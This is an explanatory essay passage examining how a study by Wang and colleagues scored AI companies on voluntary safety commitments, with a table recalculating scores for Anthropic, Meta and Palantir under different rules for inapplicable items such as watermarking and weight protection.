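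A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the item described. Without such evidence it got zero, so a zero can mean that the company broke its commitment or kept it but published no evidence. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

Wang and colleagues generally counted an item as kept when they decided it didn't apply. Anthropic made no models that produce sound or images, so it received all four points for marking such content as AI-generated. This rule helped make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, with an average of 92%. Among the eight companies that made sound or image models, the average was 84%.

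Meta scored 20 out of 30. It got none of the three points for protecting model weights, which cover cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting staff access. The researchers found that Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but had not shown that it did so. They included these items in the score even though they were assessing Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could download.

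The commitment to guard model weights covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Llama 3.3 was unreleased until the day Meta published it. A thief who took the weights a month earlier could have used them before Meta finished its safety tests. The items therefore applied to Meta before the release, and it seems fair to ask for evidence. A scorer who looked only at the period after release could reasonably disagree.

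The table shows how each rule would affect three companies. The recalculations use the study's item-by-item scores. The row for Meta assumes, for comparison, that the three items on weights didn't apply. Palantir supplies software to governments and companies and, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models, so they treated seven items as inapplicable to it.

| Company | Items treated as inapplicable | Counted as kept | Counted as failed | Left out |
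|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 on watermarking | 24 of 30 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Meta | 3 on protecting weights | 23 of 30 (77%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Palantir | 4 on watermarking and 3 on protecting weights | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |

In the published scores, Anthropic leads Meta by 13 percentage points, 80% to 67%. If the same rule applied to both companies' items in the table, the lead would shrink to about three points or disappear. Most of the gap therefore depends on whether a company that publishes its weights should have to prove that it protected them before release. The smaller lead wouldn't show that Meta behaved as well as Anthropic.

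The study seems to give Palantir two different scores, 47% in its chart and 36.7% (11 out of 30) in its text. Palantir would score 11 out of 30 if the three items on weights counted as failed and the four on watermarking counted as kept. The average score for protecting weights also appears as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and raising Palantir's score on those items from zero to full marks accounts for the whole difference. The most likely explanation is a late change in how the researchers treated inapplicable items.

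Leaving inapplicable promises out fits the probability model best. If neither kind of developer could have broken a promise, both were certain to have a clean record on it, so it does not change the ratio. Counting the promise as kept would credit a developer for something it had no chance to break, while counting it as broken would unfairly penalize a company like Anthropic for not making an image generator.

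Counting a promise as failed makes sense when publishing the weights broke it, as in the earlier example of a promise to monitor a model for as long as people use it. Leaving that promise out of the score would reward the developer for escaping its commitment.

Percentages also don't show how many promises remain. Suppose Meta keeps the three of its eight post-release promises that still apply in full to a downloaded copy of Muse Spark Open. Meta scores 100% if the other five are counted as kept or left out, and 38% if they are counted as failed. "Three kept out of three, with five others weakened by open release" is longer, but it shows both how Meta behaved and how few chances it had to behave badly.

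Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor commitments to each company's role and require regular public reports on what companies did to meet them. They point to a page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the steps it has taken. An open-weight developer could publish a similar page that also shows when each promise stopped applying to a model and why.
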